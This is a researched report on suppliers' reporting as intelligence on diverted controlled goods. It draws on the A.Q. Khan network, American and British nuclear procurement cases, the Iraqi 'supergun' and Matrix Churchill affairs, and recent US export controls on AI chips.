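# Manufacturer and distributor reporting as a source of intelligence on diverted goods, from centrifuge parts to AI chips

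## What can a supplier know about diversion that a government cannot?

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user, use or place other than the one its seller declared or a government licensed. Buyers for Pakistan's nuclear programme used it to equip a uranium enrichment plant, and US officials now worry about it in the trade in AI chips. Governments have customs officers, licensing offices and intelligence services to catch diversion, but the first person to deal with a dishonest buyer usually works in sales at a company that makes or distributes the good. Suppliers are all such companies, from the manufacturer to the last reseller. What they notice can become diversion intelligence, which is information that helps a government detect, trace or stop diversion. Around 2014, the nonproliferation researchers Kurzrok and Hund noted in *Stopping Illicit Procurement* that the US Commerce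 Department had told companies that information from industry is often the most helpful in pursuing cases.

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules. Many of the goods are dual-use, which *Part 730*, the opening part of the BIS regulations, defines as having civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. Governments don't want to ban the trade in vacuum pumps or machine tools, because nearly all the buyers run factories. The control therefore depends on judging the buyer, who may be lying.

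### An order that goes astray

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer in Ohio makes a vacuum pump that can be used in either food packaging or uranium enrichment. A distributor in Singapore, which resells pumps from several makers, orders forty for a trading company in Dubai. The trading company claims to be fitting out a packaging plant there, but no such plant exists. The trading company is a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the end user (the person or organisation that finally operates the goods). When the pumps reach Dubai, its staff relabel the crates and send them to an enrichment laboratory in a third country. That last leg is the diversion, and it can happen without the manufacturer or the distributor knowing.

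The paperwork would not reveal the diversion. If the pump needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the parties. BIS's definitions for applicants distinguish the purchaser, who agrees to buy the goods, from the ultimate consignee, who receives them abroad, and the end user, who finally uses them and cannot be a mere intermediary. The manufacturer enters the packaging plant as end user because that is the information the distributor passed on.

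If the pump falls just short of the specification at which controls begin, the exporter may file only an export declaration and no license application. Distributors often keep their customers' names to themselves for competitive reasons. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), when a foreign distributor refuses to name its customers even on request, the exporter reports the distributor as the ultimate consignee and marks it as a reseller. The official record then ends with the distributor in Singapore. The distributor knows it sold to the front company, but only the front company knows about the laboratory.

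### The Khan network and the AI chip controls

The most notorious buyer to work this way was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. According to the Nuclear Museum, Khan joined the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands in 1972 and returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen blueprints for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that concentrates the form of uranium useful in reactors and bombs, and a plant needs thousands of them. Khan also knew which European companies to buy from, and a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) ranks this above his knowledge of the technology itself. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), drawing on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that agents for Pakistan's programme often paid up to 50% over the market price. When governments tightened their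 controls in the late 1970s, the agents bought single components instead of whole units. In *Unsung heroes*, a column in The News International, Khan recalled buying from well-known German firms through a local agent and called the purchases "legal, legitimate deals". Some probably were, since Fitzpatrick notes that this trade often exploited gaps in national rules without breaking any explicit law.

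By the 1980s Khan was also looking for customers. He offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, struck a first deal with it between 1989 and 1991, and from 2000 took an order that grew to 10,000 machines, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The business ended when Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. Iran also bought centrifuge parts and designs, and the United States believes that North Korea did too, according to the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009). Each centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so the Libyan order alone required about a million parts, according to a think-tank study reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. No secret workshop could make that many from scratch. The network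 contracted with workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and elsewhere, which imported metals, equipment and subcomponents from companies that sold them on the open market. The IAEA found that firms or other entities in 13 countries had made or shipped goods for Libya.

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. It revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries, a requirement restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 but said four months later that it would not enforce it.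 That December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip in return for 25% of the revenue, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against such sales in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese firms have been training their models in data centres abroad, as The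 Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported, so a chip can be where its seller declared and still serve a company that could not have bought it.

### Four kinds of information

Suppliers hold four kinds of information relevant to diversion: enquiries, refused orders, sales and shipping records, and what they learn from contact after the sale.

An enquiry, a request for a price or availability made before any order, is the earliest sign a supplier gets. It shows which item a programme lacks, to what specification and in what quantity. In *Unfair Trade*, Tarvainen (2009), then head of the IAEA's nuclear trade analysis unit, wrote that the agency's work with companies rests on the premise that a secret programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces there. Suppose the Dubai company had first written straight to Ohio for forty pumps, and a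 sales engineer had asked what it meant to package and got no sensible answer. Three weeks later, an order for forty of the same model arrives from Singapore. Apart from the buyers, only the manufacturer can connect the order to the earlier enquiry.

Kurzrok and Hund concede that the purchase of any single item is likely to be ambiguous. They cite a large European parts manufacturer whose sales offices around the world received identical quotation requests from one prospective buyer, presumably in the hope that some office would skip its checks. Each request could look routine to the office that received it, and the company could see the pattern only by comparing requests across offices.

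A refused order comes later and contains more information. By then the buyer has usually given a company name, a delivery address, a means of payment and some account of the end use, and the supplier has asked questions and found the answers unsatisfactory. Even a false account is useful, because the buyer may well repeat it to the next supplier. Fitzpatrick writes that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often used two or three agents or front companies to seek the same product, to make sure of at least one sale. Iraq calculated, usually correctly, that a government that blocked one order would not investigate hard enough to find the others. A supplier that reports a refusal gives investigators a reason to look for those other channels while the buyer is still seeking the product.

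Customs and licensing data cannot replace a supplier's report of an enquiry it refused or ignored, because customs records begin with a shipment and licensing records with an application, and such an enquiry leads to neither. By contrast, when a licensing office denies an application, it has a file on it, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear export rules, tell one another about their denials. Unless an intelligence service or the police happen to be watching the buyer, only the supplier can report a refused or ignored enquiry, and Kurzrok and Hund warn that "discarded data are lost intelligence". They also describe an indictment in which a suspect, talking to an undercover federal agent, allegedly sought at least 21 sensitive items from US companies over two years, but most buyers presumably do not reveal their plans to an agent.

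Sales and shipping records exist only once a sale goes through, so they are better for tracing diversion than for preventing it. They tie a particular item, often by serial number, to a buyer, an address and a payment. The supplier's advantage is smallest here, since officials have their own export declarations and even outsiders can work from trade data. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by the Washington research group C4ADS, used trade activity and network structure to identify 46 entities at high risk of buying illicitly for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Suppliers can still add information that official data lack. A distributor's ledger lists customers that the distributor would not name to the manufacturer. Suppliers also have records of sales that needed no licence, and the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* points out that governments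 do not always see such sales in advance. It was written by the team of Project Alpha, a British government-sponsored initiative that worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies.

These records are reliable only if the buyer is honest, though. According to court documents that Fitzpatrick summarises, two members of Khan's network in South Africa ordered flow meters and other equipment from Germany by altering earlier orders from an innocent South African company. A German sales clerk who checked the file would have found a respectable customer. The goods went to South Africa, then to Dubai, and then to Pakistan's centrifuge plants.

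Contact after the sale is the supplier's best chance of finding out where a good really is. Pumps and servers need new parts, and an engineer who goes to fit them sees the building. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists warning signs that include requests to service an item that probably never had the licence it needed, or to maintain one that somebody has altered for a more advanced use. BIS also tells sellers to be wary of a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance, and Kurzrok and Hund suggest that such a buyer may intend to resell. These signs can come years late, and a buyer who can manage repairs alone may never get in touch. But if the laboratory does send a pump back to Ohio, the supplier can use the serial number to trace it to the Singapore order.

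None of this makes suppliers better informed than governments overall. A pump maker probably knows better than any official how many pumps a packaging plant needs, but it does not know who owns the trading company in Dubai. Telegrams in a digital archive at the University of Maryland show that by the autumn of 1986 the US government believed that a Pakistani firm, Multinational Inc., was a "procurement agent" for Khan's network. Pakistani agents were trying to get aluminium tubes in West Germany at the time, and a tube seller could hardly have worked out the firm's role from an order form. Project Alpha's team found that firms often have no option but to apply for a licence and rely on the government's judgement of the risk. Suppliers tend to see signs of diversion earlier than governments do, but they see less of the wider picture, and a warning is most useful when someone can combine what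 both know.

### Knowing and telling

A supplier may know about diversion and not report it. A government that receives no report cannot tell whether the company saw nothing or saw something and kept quiet, so it is easy to confuse what suppliers can know with what they will tell.

US guidance does not always require suppliers to investigate customers or report suspicions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that they may generally take a customer's word, with no duty to verify it, unless they see a red flag. A red flag is a warning sign that should make a seller look further, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Companies may not "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff steer customers away from discussing end use. If a red flag appears and the company's questions fail to resolve it, the company should either drop the deal or submit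 the facts to BIS and wait. A supplier that drops the deal can therefore comply fully without telling the government what it learned.

Kurzrok and Hund's interviews suggest that many firms ignored suspicious orders without reporting them. Numerous industry officials said they avoided volunteering information to the government. US law did not then require firms to report suspicious behaviour, and it did not protect those that volunteered tips about suspected violations, so a report might only draw attention to the firm's own legal exposure. Many officials considered ignoring the order a fair compromise, because it kept the company out of trouble and kept the buyer from getting the goods there, though the buyer could still try another company.

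## Which suppliers warned the authorities about nuclear orders, and what came of it?

Some suppliers reported suspicious orders, and a few of those reports kept goods out of a nuclear weapons programme. Most of the orders came from Pakistan, but not all of those came from A.Q. Khan. Khan bought for the enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, from which he had won his independence, did its own buying, and so did private traders who served the Pakistani military. Khan also sold to Iran and Libya. Calling all of this "the Khan network" can make a supplier's tip look more damaging to Khan than it was.

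### Frits Veerman and the Dutch suppliers

The best-known early warning about Khan came from his colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, the Amsterdam engineering firm that employed Khan while it worked for Urenco. Veerman told an official working group that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. A review published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publications service, dates that statement to 9 September 1976. By then Khan had been in Pakistan for nine months.

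The Dutch authorities already had their own suspicions about Khan. Spector's *The New Nuclear Nations* (1985) reports that they barred him from further enrichment work after several incidents in mid-1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said on Dutch radio and television in 2005 that the security service knew about Khan before Veerman came forward, and that the CIA had asked it not to intervene. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) recounts his remarks. Lubbers was speaking some thirty years after the events, but if he was right, a fuller warning from Veerman would have changed little, because the service was already leaving Khan alone at the CIA's request.

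After Veerman spoke up, the police held him in an Amsterdam prison, for three days according to the Socialist Party and two according to Worthy News' *Dutch Nuclear Whistleblower Suddenly Dies At 76*. Officials there allegedly told him to keep his mouth shut. He also lost his job. In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that FDO had changed his duties and then dismissed him because of his report, as the interior minister, Ollongren (2020), told parliament. The authority did not examine the state's conduct. The national ombudsman had examined it in 1986 and found nothing improper in the security service's behaviour, according to the minister's answers in Tweede Kamer (2020). Veerman maintained that his employer and the state had acted together against him, and Transparency International Nederland (2021) was still asking the government for recognition on his behalf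 45 years after his warning.

Khan wrote to two former colleagues at FDO in December 1976 and the following summer, asking for classified details of an etching technique and of the shock absorbers in Urenco's centrifuges. Both refused, and FDO eventually passed the requests to the authorities, who used them to indict Khan. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. But Spector notes that FDO did not report its own sale of a computerised measuring machine to Pakistan in 1977. FDO had built the machine for Urenco's plant at Almelo, and Urenco had backed out of the purchase. A Dutch official described the arrival of Khan's aides as a "gift from heaven" for a small firm stuck with an expensive and apparently unique machine.

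Van Doorne Transmissie, a maker of car transmissions partly owned by the Dutch state, made and exported 6,500 hardened steel tubes to Pakistan between 1976 and 1979. In 1977 its managing director told a visiting official of the economics ministry that the tubes were for a gas centrifuge project. The ministry warned the company repeatedly, orally and in writing, but it kept exporting them. At the trial the prosecution had to prove that the tubes were "specially designed" for centrifuges. Its own technical witness conceded that they might also suit aircraft landing gear or car transmissions, and the court acquitted the company. More reporting would not have helped Dutch officials, because they knew the end use while the tubes were still leaving the country. They needed a rule that covered the tubes, and the Netherlands later adopted one that listed such tubes by technical specification.

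### Emerson's inverters

Britain had the same difficulty with inverters, devices that turn ordinary current into the high-frequency current that drives centrifuge motors. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy some from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, the British arm of an American company. The stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials already suspected a centrifuge plant, but they saw no way under British law to stop the export and did nothing. They admitted this in a March 1978 note to Washington, which Locke, a State Department official, attached to his memorandum *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978). By then Emerson had received a second enquiry, with a slightly different specification that strengthened the suspicion, and an American and a West German firm were competing for the business. The British thought they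 had time to change the regulations. Locke told them that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

On 21 July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament, asked in the House of Commons about inverters that a German company called TEAM was buying for Pakistan (Hansard 1978). Somebody had evidently told him a good deal, but he did not name an informant in his question. It is often said that a rival supplier exposed the deal by alerting him, but this remains hearsay. Officials had already known about Emerson's dealings for two years. How they first found out is still unclear, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

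Allaun made the matter public, and the government acted soon afterwards. Britain amended its export order on 19 October, according to an Indian minister's chronology in Rajya Sabha (1978), and Hansard (1979) gives 9 November as the start of the control on inverters. The question may have hurried officials, although they had been considering a change since March. Ministers decided to require a licence and then refuse it, according to an archive's summary of Foreign Office papers, *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023). They also wanted to keep their specific suspicions out of any explanation to Pakistan because they feared an overreaction.

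The ban stopped part of the order. Allaun told parliament in July 1979 that a third of the inverters had already gone to Pakistan, contrary to earlier assurances, and that the rest were finished but still in the factory. British officials did not expect the ban to achieve much more. The buyer already owned similar inverters from an earlier contract, had engineers trained to repair them and could probably have an ordinary electronics manufacturer copy them, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). The Foreign Office thought delay might be the best available outcome, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023).

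Britain also asked other supplier countries to follow its ban, a request summarised in the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978). Khan's buyers responded by seeking parts instead. In the summer of 1980 two Pakistani officials brought a shopping list to Canada, where an engineer named Abdul Aziz Khan and two accomplices bought inverter components through small electrical shops in Montreal. The American and Canadian manufacturers suspected nothing. Police arrested the three men that August over a consignment marked "condensers and resistors", after nine similar ones had apparently got through.

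In 1980, Emerson voluntarily told Britain's Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order for inverters and described the money it had lost on an earlier contract with Weargate, a British intermediary, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). It was willing to make the goods but knew a sale would look bad if it became public. Its report was partly a warning and partly a request for permission, which it had good reason to seek before building anything, given its earlier loss.

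### Zirconium, krytrons and maraging steel

American suppliers were more successful at getting goods stopped. In 1981 a Pakistani buyer ordered zirconium, a metal used to sheathe reactor fuel, from the manufacturer Teledyne Wah Chang. Spector writes that the company reportedly alerted the authorities. On 31 October customs agents at Kennedy Airport in New York seized 5,000 pounds of the metal, labelled as mountain climbing equipment, as handlers were loading it onto a Pakistani airliner. Pakistan needed zirconium to make its own fuel for the reactor at Karachi. The US government revoked the buyer's and the exporter's export privileges but prosecuted neither.

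Two years later Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who ran a freight company in Karachi with a branch in Houston, walked into the Massachusetts offices of EG&G and tried to buy krytrons. A krytron is a very fast electronic switch that can trigger a laser or a nuclear weapon. Vaid claimed to be buying for the University of Islamabad. The staff, startled by the over-the-counter request, told him that an export would need a licence, and they contacted the authorities. Vaid tried again by telephone and EG&G turned him down. On 31 October 1983 he ordered fifty through Electrotex, a small electrical supply store in Houston.

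EG&G filled that order on instructions from US officials, who followed the krytrons until Vaid handed them to a freight forwarder in June 1984. Customs agents then arrested him. Spector dates the arrest to June, while *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) dates it to July. If EG&G had merely refused to sell to Vaid, as many firms preferred to do, he could still have ordered through Electrotex, and a domestic order from a Houston shop might well have passed as routine if nobody had been looking out for him.

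The government then made little use of EG&G's information. Vaid pleaded guilty and spent only the months before his sentencing in jail. The judge and the prosecutor treated him as an overeager businessman. Customs officers had taken letters from him that identified his contact, S.A. Butt, as director of supply and procurement at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, but a computer check on the name found nothing. State Department officials who followed proliferation knew well that Butt organised several purchasing networks in Europe. The journalist Seymour Hersh was the first to make the connection. In the documents that Burr published, a senior arms control official concedes that the State Department "may have been reluctant to push too hard" for fear of harming relations with Pakistan, whose help it needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

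Khan's own laboratory was the customer in the next case. Late in 1986 Arshad Pervez, a Canadian born in Pakistan, asked Carpenter Technology of Pennsylvania about maraging steel, a very strong nickel alloy used in centrifuges. A Carpenter official knew that exports of the steel to Pakistan were restricted and contacted the government, according to a prosecutor interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Exporter Pleads Guilty in Nuclear Case*. In May 1985 the Commerce Department had written to the company about maraging steel exports, according to the list of trial exhibits in the Wilson Center's *United States v. Arshad Pervez*. That letter may well be why Carpenter recognised the enquiry as suspect, though nobody has shown that it was.

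Pervez wanted raw steel bars, which needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know that they were for enrichment. Whether the sale was controlled therefore depended on Carpenter's judgement of the buyer. The company corresponded with Pervez about prices while undercover agents recorded him, and he was arrested in July 1987. Two Carpenter officials later testified at the trial, according to a note by Schwartz, a State Department lawyer. A jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts that December.

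The steel was for Khan Research Laboratories at Kahuta. Pervez had also tried to buy beryllium, a metal used to start the chain reaction in a bomb, for the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a State Department intelligence memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). One agent could evidently buy for both of Pakistan's programmes.

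Pervez's principal, a retired brigadier named Inam ul-Haq, escaped by leaving the United States at the last minute. Some journalists allege that State Department officials had tipped off Pakistan. The declassified record is less definite and shows that a senior US diplomat told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the department had alerted his government to an urgent issue without knowing the details of the customs investigation. Inam was later arrested in Germany and convicted in Philadelphia, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. Pervez won a retrial, accepted a lesser plea over the beryllium and left prison in 1990. A US law required the president to cut off aid to countries that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States. President Reagan invoked and waived it in the same decision in January 1988.

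### An anonymous tip and a cooperative manufacturer

The manufacturer in the 2003 spark-gap case did not give the first warning, though it often gets credit for the tip. A triggered spark gap is another fast switch, used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones and in nuclear detonators. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad unrelated to A.Q. Khan, asked Asher Karni, a trader in Cape Town, to find 200 of them. Karni approached the French sales representative of PerkinElmer, the American manufacturer. The representative quoted a price and said that Karni would need a US licence and would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni at first declined the deal, but after Humayun Khan pressed him, he turned to a broker in New Jersey.

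In July an anonymous source told US agents about the plan, including the broker, the quantity and the route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005). The agents approached PerkinElmer only after this tip, and the company agreed to disable the spark gaps before delivering them. The agents tracked the first 66 to Cape Town, through the United Arab Emirates and on to Pakistan. They arrested Karni when he flew to Colorado for a skiing holiday on New Year's Day 2004. He pleaded guilty and received a 36-month sentence, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005).

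The informant seems to have been reading Karni's email. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) considered several suspects, among them people at Eagle Technology, the Cape Town firm that had dismissed Karni in 2002 for competing with it. Eagle had a grievance against Karni and stood to benefit from losing a competitor, but nobody has established who sent the tips. Seema Gahlaut, an export control researcher interviewed for the article, put the odds at "fifty-fifty" that Karni's deals would have stayed hidden without the tips.

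PerkinElmer had some chance of noticing on its own that the order was suspicious. Its spokesman said that customers usually bought five or six spark gaps at a time. Karni's office had named a hospital in Soweto as the end user, but in 2005 a urologist there said that the hospital owned only one kidney-stone machine, bought the year after the order. A telephone call to the hospital might have revealed that the stated end use was false. But the order came from an American broker, in instalments, for shipment to South Africa, and such sales did not need the licence required for Pakistan. The French representative had received a more direct clue and responded by explaining the rules. The published accounts do not mention any report to the authorities at that stage.

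Karni continued his other business during the investigation. In August 2003, a month after the first tip, he acquired two controlled oscilloscopes in the United States and diverted them to Pakistan through South Africa. Oscilloscopes measure fast electrical signals and can be used in testing nuclear weapons. Unlike the spark gaps, these worked. The case involved Pakistan's military procurement and was separate from A.Q. Khan's business, which was then close to collapse for other reasons.

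### The suppliers to Libya

No supplier is known to have warned the authorities about the centrifuges that Khan's network was building for Libya, its largest order. The parts that US and Italian authorities took off the freighter BBC China in October 2003 came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian manufacturer. Scomi had contracted to make thousands of aluminium components of 14 types, up to about 15% of the parts the network wanted for Libya, according to the study reported in Dawn.

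Scomi denied that it had knowingly taken part. Its executives told reporters in February 2004 that they had negotiated the contract with B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom President Bush had just named as Khan's deputy. Tahir had said he represented Gulf Technical Industries, a trading firm in Dubai. One executive said nobody at Scomi had heard of SMB Computer, the company that Bush called a front for the network, the Taipei Times reported. The denial is partly plausible, because a machinist cannot tell what an aluminium part is for just by looking at it. Maraging steel parts would have made the purpose clearer, but those went to other workshops, if the network found any willing to make them. Still, Scomi was making thousands of precision parts for a Dubai trading company, and its managers could have asked who needed them.

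Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer, sold Scomi the aluminium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces some of the paperwork. An invoice of June 2002 includes high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuge rotors, a kind that is on international control lists and usually needs a licence. In early 2002 about a fifth of one set of tubes was of poor quality. Scomi faxed Bikar drawings of the defects, and Bikar asked its Swiss broker for a discount, which was ordinary business for a metal trader with a demanding customer. The invoices and faxes establish what Bikar sold and to whom, but the record does not include Bikar's own account of what it knew or show what its staff thought the tubes were for.

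The complaints about quality came from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at Scomi for Khan's network and at some point began informing for the CIA. Some reports date the start of that relationship to 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors say it became formal only in 2003. If the earlier date is right, US intelligence had a source inside the factory while Scomi and Bikar were still exchanging invoices, and would have learned little from a report by either company.

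### Stopping a network or watching it

Intelligence services knew enough about Khan to act years before they did. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official for nonproliferation until August 2001, said in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) that the United States could have stopped the network, as far as it then understood it, at any time. It had to choose between doing that and continuing to watch so that it could later eliminate the whole network, and he said "the case for waiting prevailed."

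An early arrest removes one agent and alerts the others. Waiting can reveal the remaining workshops, bankers and customers, but the network keeps delivering in the meantime. In April 2000 British intelligence had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By September it knew that the network was mass-producing centrifuge components. In late 2001 or early 2002 Khan delivered drawings for a nuclear warhead to Libya. In January 2003 the British judged that it had become dangerous to let the network continue, but the cargo seizure that ended the affair did not come until that October.

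Libya is the best argument for having waited. US officials said the interception persuaded Colonel Gaddafi to give up his weapons programme, and Libya then handed over the evidence that forced Pakistan to confine Khan. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state at the time, called it "a textbook case of government doing things right". George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment disagreed, pointing out that Iran had obtained centrifuge equipment and knowledge while the agencies watched, and that nobody knew what North Korea had bought. Waiting also failed to eliminate the whole network. Members of the network noticed the surveillance in the summer of 2002 and began shredding papers and deleting emails, and by 2005 European investigators saw signs that parts of it were buying for Pakistan again.

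The wish to learn more was only one reason for the delay. The CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, did not want to expose their sources. After September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Some officials maintained that the intelligence from 2000 and 2001 was too thin to act on. That is hard to reconcile with Einhorn's account, unless "stopping" the network did not require finding all of it.

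A cooperative manufacturer can make this choice easier. PerkinElmer delivered spark gaps that did not work, so agents could follow them to Islamabad without arming anyone. Without the manufacturer's help, an intelligence service that wants to follow the goods has to let working ones through. This only works if somebody recognises the order before delivery and the buyer won't test the product at once. It would have been harder with the Libyan order, for which several firms supplied hundreds of tonnes of aluminium that Scomi inspected on arrival. Tinner said that he had falsified some centrifuge components, but he insisted on good tubes in March 2002, which casts some doubt on his claim.

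A supplier may therefore remain involved in a deal after reporting it. Officials may ask it to refuse the order, ship defective goods, or fill the order as usual. A company that fills the order as usual should make sure that every branch of its government knows why.

### British companies and Iraq

Iraq's attempt to buy bomb components in 1990 followed the American pattern. CSI Technologies, a firm near San Diego, told officials that two Iraqis had tried to buy devices used in nuclear triggers, according to an NBC report cited by the Los Angeles Times (1990). EG&G said that it had again helped, by giving customs agents more than forty inoperable krytrons, apparently as decoys. In March British officers seized a consignment at Heathrow airport. *Heathrow Seizure Sheds Light on Iraqi Nuclear Capacity*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that British sources insisted the seized triggers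 were usable, and described the items the Iraqis had sought from CSI as capacitors. The accounts differ on the hardware, but in both the tip came from CSI.

Two British companies had a harder time with their own government. Their cases did not involve nuclear orders, but became the standard warning to firms thinking of informing the authorities. In April 1990 Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative member of parliament, told the House of Commons that he had contacted officials about two years earlier on behalf of Walter Somers, a West Midlands steel forging company. The company was uneasy about large steel tubes that Iraq had ordered, supposedly for the petrochemical industry. Miller said the company had offered either to withdraw from the order or to carry on with it so that the authorities could trace the goods.

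The tubes were barrel sections for enormous guns designed by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull, which the newspapers called "superguns". Officials did not stop the contracts in 1988. Most of the tubes from Walter Somers and a larger firm, Sheffield Forgemasters, had left for Iraq before customs officers seized the last of the big ones at a port in north-east England in April 1990. Customs then charged the managing director of Walter Somers, the company for which Miller had given the warning, but dropped the case that November.

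Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned machine tool maker in Coventry, sold lathes to Iraqi arms factories while its managing director, Paul Henderson, and its export sales manager, Mark Gutteridge, gave British intelligence information about those factories. Gutteridge was never charged, but customs investigators still prosecuted Henderson and two colleagues for misleading the government about what the machines were for. Ministers signed certificates to keep official documents out of court, but the judge ordered many of them released. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, admitted under cross-examination that the government had known more about the machines' likely military use than it had disclosed.

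Henderson's position was ambiguous because he was informing on a customer whose business he wanted. One part of the government was using him as a source while another built a criminal case on the premise that it had been deceived. That division created the danger for an informant company. EG&G, Carpenter and PerkinElmer worked with the agencies that would bring the prosecution, and the published accounts record no charges against any of them. But Henderson had dealt with intelligence officers, who could not easily vouch for him in public.

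### What the known cases leave out

| Goods and date | Buyer | Who raised the alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings, 1975–76 | Khan, for Pakistan | Frits Veerman, a colleague | Khan had already left with the designs; Veerman lost his job |
| Inverters, 1976–78 | Khan's enrichment programme | Unclear; a member of parliament made it public | About a third shipped before the ban |
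| Zirconium, 1981 | Pakistan's reactor fuel programme | The manufacturer, reportedly | Customs seized the metal |
| Krytrons, 1983–84 | Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission | EG&G | Agents stopped the shipment |
| Maraging steel, 1986–87 | Khan Research Laboratories | Carpenter | Agents arrested the buyer; his principal escaped |
| Nuclear trigger parts, 1990 | Iraq | CSI Technologies, reportedly | Customs seized a consignment at Heathrow |
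| "Supergun" tubes, 1988–90 | Iraq | Walter Somers, through Sir Hal Miller | Most shipped; customs seized the last sections |
| Machine tools, late 1980s | Iraq | Matrix Churchill managers, as informants | Machines shipped; customs prosecuted the managing director |
| Spark gaps, 2003 | A supplier to Pakistan's military | An anonymous source | The manufacturer disabled them; agents tracked 66 to Pakistan |
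| Centrifuge parts, 2001–03 | Khan's network, for Libya | No supplier; intelligence services were watching | Years of deliveries before the final seizure |

Of the cases in which a manufacturer warned the authorities and the goods were stopped, only Carpenter's involved Khan's own laboratory. Suppliers' warnings did more damage to other parts of Pakistan's programme than to Khan's work. They did not stop the programme, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

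This list does not show how often suppliers notice a dishonest buyer. Most of these cases are public because of an arrest, a trial or a scandal, and orders that nobody questioned rarely lead to any of those. Some came to light by luck. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who bought for Khan for years, was caught shipping a mislabelled oscilloscope in late 1983 because customs officers in a labour dispute were opening every parcel instead of the usual few. Albrecht Migule, a West German engineer, sent Pakistan 62 truckloads of equipment for a uranium conversion plant between 1977 and 1980. He bought it from firms all over West Germany that apparently did not know where it was going.

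The tips that worked also tended to involve careless buyers. Vaid asked for bomb triggers in person, and Pervez approached a steelmaker that had received a letter from the Commerce Department about the same steel. By contrast, the company of Richard Smyth, a Californian, bought krytrons inside the United States and, according to his indictment, sent 810 of them to Israel in fifteen shipments between 1980 and 1983. A seller who checked the address would have found an American firm. If that is typical, suppliers catch amateurs more often than professionals, and the known successes make suppliers look better at detecting diversion than they are.

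Secrecy, by contrast, probably makes the public record understate how much suppliers helped. Some presumably gave help that never came up in court, and an agency that hoped to keep watching a buyer would have had good reason not to mention them. In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip that a shipment was about to leave Malaysia for Libya, and public accounts do not identify the source.

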